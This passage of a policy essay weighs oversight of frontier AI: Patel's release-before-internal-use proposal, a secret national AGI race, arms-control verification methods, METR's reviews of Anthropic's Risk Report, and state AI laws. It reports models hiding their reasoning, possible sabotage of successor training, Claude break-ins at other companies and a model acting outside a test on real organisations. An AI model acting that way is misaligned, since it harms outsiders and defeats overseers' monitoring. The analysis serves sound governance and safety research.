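A waiting period slows development, but a company could keep its model secret throughout and then use it. On 2 December Patel proposed an amendment to prevent this by barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. He hopes this would help researchers find and fix flaws, alert governments and the public to what AI can do, keep the leading company from gaining extreme power, and make the race less intense. Brinton had suggested a similar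 rule in November, with no fixed wait, and argued that it would still let the United States keep its lead over China.

Patel would let companies delay a model's release while they built safeguards against its use for weapons and cyberattacks. They could perhaps also train the public version to refuse advanced AI research, so that adversaries could not use it to catch up. Those refusals would make the public trial less informative, because customers could see how the model writes software or answers medical questions but not how the unrestricted version behaves when asked to design a more powerful AI.

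The rule would also make preparing a model for release the quickest way to get a better one. A company that wanted to win the race would therefore hurry through that preparation and might release the model before the safeguards were ready.

### Is a model unsafe for the public also unsafe for research?

Patel argues that if a company doesn't trust a model with the public, it should trust it even less to build the next one. In his view, the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor. For example, if monitors cannot catch a model helping a customer make a biological weapon, the company cannot rely on them to catch AI agents secretly corrupting the next model's training data.

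The main objection to Patel's claim is that misuse and misalignment are different dangers. A model that has no aims of its own and does whatever anyone asks would be reckless to release, because some users would ask for weapons, but it might be fairly safe to use for research if the company's staff were trustworthy. Patel's claim is therefore too general, because a company must stop strangers from manipulating a model before releasing it but doesn't necessarily have to do so before using it for internal research.

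Misuse and misalignment also call for partly different safeguards. Filters and customer identity checks help against misuse. To guard against a misaligned model, a company has to inspect the model's work for sabotage and limit what it can access.

Good monitoring helps prevent both misuse by the public and harm from misaligned models inside the company. If a monitor misses one in every 10,000 dangerous acts and members of the public make a million attempts at misuse, about 100 will succeed. Few employees would attempt misuse, but thousands of copies of a misaligned model inside the company could also make a million attempts, and about 100 of those would succeed.

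Whether Patel is right therefore depends on why the company is withholding the model. If the only worry is that determined users could persuade it to help them, it might still be safe to use for research. But Mills's sources said that the most advanced models were hard to control and sometimes hid their reasoning. Patel's argument is strong for such models, because they would have more opportunity to do lasting damage if they helped build their successors. The Hugging Face attack also showed that a model can harm outsiders before its release.

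A perfectly obedient model used in secret would be safe only if the people giving it instructions were trustworthy, and someone planning a takeover would want such a model.

In a forum post the day after Patel's essay, AdamYedidia wrote that the essay had substantially changed his mind in favour of releasing very powerful models, though he would prefer to stop the development of more advanced models altogether. He was less convinced that a trouble-free public trial would provide much evidence that a model was safe to use for self-improvement. This is a good point, because customers do not give a model access to its successor's training. Ninety days is also a short test for rare failures. A model that caused one serious incident a year on average would have a 78% chance of causing none in that time.

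### A secret government project

Some people want the US government to lead the development of superintelligence, partly because they think it could protect the work better than private companies. They argue that whoever builds superintelligence first will have an overwhelming military advantage, so the United States and its allies must build it before an authoritarian government does. They also think that a race is inevitable and that trusting China to hold back would be naive. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

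Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race would defeat its own purpose by endangering the country that raced. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

The most immediate danger is war. If an American project were about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, the Chinese government would see it as a threat to the country's survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the Americans finished, probably with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this:

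1. China could fail to understand the importance of superintelligence, which contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed.
2. The United States could keep the project secret, which is probably impossible for something so large.
3. China could believe that it might win, but then the race would be close and the United States could lose.

Partial secrecy could be especially dangerous. If the Chinese government learned through spying that a secret US AI project existed, but not how close the project was to success, China might attack early to avoid being too late. American voters might still know nothing about the project.

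Katzke and Futerman also point out that a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Losing control is more likely under their assumptions, because a decisive advantage requires capabilities to grow extremely fast, and fast growth would make the system hardest to control. Even if the government kept control, the few people directing the system would gain enormous power at home. Racing makes this concentration of power worse because it requires speed and secrecy, which prevent public debate.

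They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma" instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state is better off racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears that the other will. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If the chance that its rival holds back is *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so the state should hold back if *p* is more than one half. Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder because a state that could hide a project cannot easily convince its rival that it has none.

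The argument is persuasive if superintelligence would arrive suddenly and overturn nuclear deterrence. If its military effects came gradually, other countries would have time to catch up and less reason to attack, but there would also be less reason to race. Attacking the United States would also be enormously risky, because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this, but think a government might take that risk if the alternative were permanent insecurity.

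A government might also want a national project for more modest reasons, such as better security. Their argument applies less to a project that does not aim for a decisive advantage, although a rival might not believe that its aims are limited.

Lifland wants the United States to pause its AI research and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China were determined to race anyway, he would want the United States to resume its research, but as slowly as it could without losing the race. This plan could lead to a slowdown without relying on trust alone, but the United States would lose some of its lead while it negotiated.

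Katzke and Futerman think governments could enforce an agreement because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That separation looks less likely now than in 2024. According to the leaked letter that Patel cites, Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use. The company uses the same family of models to serve ordinary customers and to build more powerful models, so an inspector would have to distinguish between the two kinds of work.

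## Whether outsiders can check a secret project without spreading its secrets

Anyone who inspects a secret project closely enough to vouch for it will probably learn things its owners would rather hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections between states must be thorough enough to prove that a country is keeping an agreement, but inspections that thorough may also show a rival where to attack. If no level of inspection is both convincing and safe, two countries may keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

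One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors searched the country for banned weapons, and the United States used the inspections to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security forces. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed some of those forces' bases. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons by then but still obstructed the inspectors, which looked like proof of guilt. It also had an ordinary reason to obstruct them, since it didn't want an enemy to know its weaknesses.

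### Two conditions for inspection

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute the difference to two features. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. In the 1970s, for example, space rockets stood on open launch pads while nuclear missiles sat in underground silos at isolated sites. The other is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Ships are so widely used that an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships may learn about many other vessels.

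An example with invented numbers shows how these features combine. Suppose a state that cheats on an agreement gains 3 if it escapes notice and loses 6 if inspectors catch it. It can expect to lose by cheating once the chance of being caught exceeds one in three. If each visit has a 10% chance of exposing a cheat, four visits are enough to deter cheating. If military work looks like civilian work and the chance per visit falls to 5%, eight are needed. Each visit reduces the host's security by 1, or by 2 if the technology is highly integrated, and the agreement is worth 10 to the host.

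| Technology | Visits needed | Security cost | Worth agreeing? | Vaynman and Volpe's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 4 | 4 | Yes | Long-range ballistic missiles |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 8 | 8 | Barely | Nuclear technology |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 4 | 8 | Barely | Warships and aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 8 | 16 | No | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons |

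Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". They examined 24 military technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in that zone. They do not claim that technology alone decides whether states cooperate. With so few cases, other differences among the technologies could explain part of the pattern.

Nuclear inspections have been intrusive because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks much like one that enriches it for bombs. States could accept them because nuclear technology has few other uses, so an inspector in a centrifuge plant learns little about the host's tanks or factories.

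Military and civilian biotechnology are hard to tell apart, partly because the dangerous agents are microscopic, and biotechnology is also part of medicine, farming and food production. It therefore seems to belong in the dead zone. The Biological Weapons Convention is only an apparent exception, because negotiators reached agreement by leaving out inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a system for checking compliance, objecting that visits could expose both its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

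Most AI belongs there too, because the same chips and often the same models serve armies, banks and schools. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be an exception, but that depends on what an agreement forbids. Inspectors could enforce a limit on the number of advanced chips in a data centre by counting them, without seeing any model. To enforce a ban on using AI to design better AI, they would have to examine the research itself, which is what a company most wants to hide from competitors.

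### Three physicists and the American stockpile

In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists with security clearances to review the safety of American nuclear warheads. Sidney Drell of Stanford University led the panel. The other members were John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. They studied classified designs and published an unclassified report that December.

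A warhead contains ordinary explosive that squeezes its nuclear material. Under an American safety rule from 1968, if that explosive is detonated at a single point, the chance of a nuclear explosion larger than four pounds of TNT must be below one in a million. Designers had relied on simplified calculations to show that warheads met this rule. By 1990 computers could simulate an accident in three dimensions, and the panel reported that for some warheads the risk was greater than people had believed. Only about a quarter of the stockpile used a newer explosive that is much less likely to go off in a fire or crash.

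Two weapons stood out as accident risks. Fuelled bombers waiting on runways carried the SRAM-A, a short-range missile whose warhead could be caught in a fuel fire. The Navy's Trident II missile carried W88 warheads, which contained the more sensitive explosive and surrounded a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate.

Defence Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM-A missiles off the alert bombers that June, six months before the report appeared. The panel does not deserve all the credit, because the directors of the weapons laboratories had already warned Congress and newspapers had reported the danger. Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013) that engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, had been pressing for safer weapons on alert aircraft since 1974. Insiders knew about the danger for years before anyone with enough authority acted, as with the Chernobyl control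 rods.

The Navy kept the W88. When the United States refurbished the warhead three decades later, it replaced the old explosive with a fresh supply of the same type.

The panel shows that outsiders can examine some of the world's most closely guarded weapon designs and tell the public that some are unsafe, without explaining how to build the weapons. But its members could only recommend changes, and not all of them were outsiders, since Foster had run a laboratory that designed such weapons.

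### Recognising a warhead without seeing inside it

Drell and his colleagues worked for their own country's legislature. A foreign inspector checking that a rival is dismantling its warheads can't be shown the designs, but if the inspector measures nothing, the rival could hand over fakes.

In 1989 American and Soviet scientists measured the radiation from a nuclear cruise missile aboard a Soviet ship in the Black Sea. The detector easily confirmed that a warhead was there, but the radiation spectrum also contained clues to what the warhead was made of. One remedy is to put a computer between the detector and the inspector and let it display only a green or red light. But both countries then have to trust the computer, and each suspects the other of tampering with it.

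In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. An inspector compares the suspect item with a warhead known to be genuine and learns only whether the two match.

1. The host prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors in secret. Each detector starts with a count already on it, equal to a fixed total minus the number of neutrons that a genuine warhead would let through at that position.
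2. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the genuine warhead and which goes behind the suspect item.
3. A beam of neutrons passes through each object, and the detectors add the neutrons that reach them.
4. The inspector reads the final counts.

Suppose the fixed total is 10,000. Behind a thick part of the warhead, where 2,000 neutrons get through, the detector starts at 8,000. Behind a thin part, where 6,000 get through, it starts at 4,000. Every detector finishes near 10,000, so the results don't reveal which parts are thick. If a fake lets 6,500 neutrons through the thin part, that detector reads 10,500, which is well outside the random variation of about 100.

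A dishonest host could set the detectors' starting counts to make a fake warhead look genuine. But the inspector might put those detectors behind the genuine warhead, where they would give the wrong total. The host has a 50% chance of avoiding detection each time, and less than one chance in 1,000 of avoiding it ten times in a row.

Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 with arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and could tell when two arrangements differed. Cubes are far easier to test than a warhead in a working weapons plant, and no arms control treaty has used the method. The host would have to position a real warhead very precisely, because a misalignment would produce a pattern that revealed part of its shape. The inspector also needs a genuine warhead for comparison, perhaps one chosen at random from a missile on duty, and the test cannot find warheads hidden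 elsewhere.

Yonadav Shavit suggested a related approach for AI in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of a model's weights during training, and the developer would keep a full record of how it trained the model. Inspectors could later rerun a few randomly chosen parts of the training and check whether they produced the same fingerprints. They would learn whether the developer had told the truth about how long it trained the model and on what data, without the weights having to leave a secure site.

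This could enforce a limit on training, but it would not show that a model is safe. An inspector can recognise a warhead by comparing it with another warhead, but nobody has a powerful AI system known to be safe to use as a reference. Checking a safety case still requires people to read the evidence and judge it.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's private report

METR's work with Anthropic is the best-documented attempt at such a check for AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. The argument combined separate claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The public version omitted some material.

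METR staff read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied on that document alone for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any passage, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, though mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

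The passages missing from the public version included examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would therefore have been too reassured, even if Anthropic had good reasons for every deletion. The reviewers could publish the direction of the error without the examples, as selective secrecy is supposed to allow, but readers still cannot judge how large the error was.

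The verdict is also less reassuring about future models. If limited ability is the main reason the risk is low, that reason weakens with each more capable model, and the reviewers doubted that the company's methods would detect the change.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the same report, drew on more private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. As in METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic could redact non-public facts, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on them.

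Earlier reviews began on a smaller scale. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators read internal documents, sent written questions and interviewed staff. One of their follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice that some of its employees misunderstood how its training might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. For a review in March 2026, METR read five passages omitted from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR judged Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate but accepted the company's conclusion because of other evidence. It expected Anthropic to revise its public report.

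Preparing for an outside review can expose mistakes. Anthropic had found Claude's three break-ins at other companies by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering material for METR's review came across records the search had missed. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic found before METR had reviewed anything. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

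### What the law requires

METR sees only what companies agree to show it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some disclosure from developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the disclosure rules apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from their internal use of models. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of that internal risk, by default every three months. The public doesn't see the summaries. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

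The law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so its effect depends largely on what those frameworks contain. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law's definition of these incidents mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, along with some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A break-in by an AI agent may therefore not count if nobody is injured.

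Its whistleblower protection is also narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, when they warn state or federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a serious danger. It does not cover talking to a private evaluator such as METR, which was at issue in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

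New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It has no whistleblower section, so employees depend on the state's general labour law. Both laws use a threshold of computing power, so a company that learns to train dangerous models below it could escape them.

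The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act against them since August 2026. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models, to use independent outside evaluators in most cases, and not to retaliate against workers who raise concerns with the authorities. The main duties are tied to putting a model on the European market, so most of them may not apply to a model that a company keeps entirely for its own research.

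In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would go much further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it was still a discussion draft in early December, with one Republican backer. The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let a new Commerce Department regulator block dangerous models, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A rival bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but the company may have used the model internally for months by then. Evaluators already inside the company could examine it earlier.

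### What makes a reviewer effective

Access matters most at the beginning, because a reviewer who sees only the developer's own account can find gaps in the argument but not facts the developer left out. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they used internally. In a June 2026 progress report, METR said deeper access had let it put limits on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

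Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced that six METR staff had begun to receive company computers, desks and roughly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic kept no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

Each outsider with such access also adds a way for secrets to leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run up charges on public AI models, and in May, others tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

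One reason to have a few reviewers with deep access instead of many is that the first few provide most of the benefit, while each additional one adds nearly as much risk of a leak as the last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each outside organisation has a 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw and a 2% chance a year of leaking something important. Five organisations would have an 83% chance of finding the flaw and a 10% chance a year of a leak. Twenty would almost always find it, but the yearly chance of a leak would rise to 33%.

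A small group checking a secret project has to be both expert and independent, and such people are hard to find. The people who best understand advanced AI have often worked at the companies that build it, or have friends there. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that by the standards for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

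That criticism came a month before the new access began, and METR's reviews have since been harsher than one would expect from a captured organisation. But Gyges is right about authority. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors work for an agency that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot remove them.

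Government reviewers are more independent of the company, and at least one has published an embarrassing result. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which it had asked to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, its usual practice at the time, so it was admitting its own mistake as well as warning about the model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

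None of these reviewers could order a company to stop. METR and the Drell panel could publish, while the civilian regulators who reviewed American naval reactors could only advise. A reviewer whose only power is to publish depends on readers understanding enough to put pressure on the developer, so every redaction weakens it. A reviewer that could halt a training run would not have to convince the public first, so it could keep more of the evidence secret. But outsiders would then have little way of knowing if it failed to halt a run that it should have.
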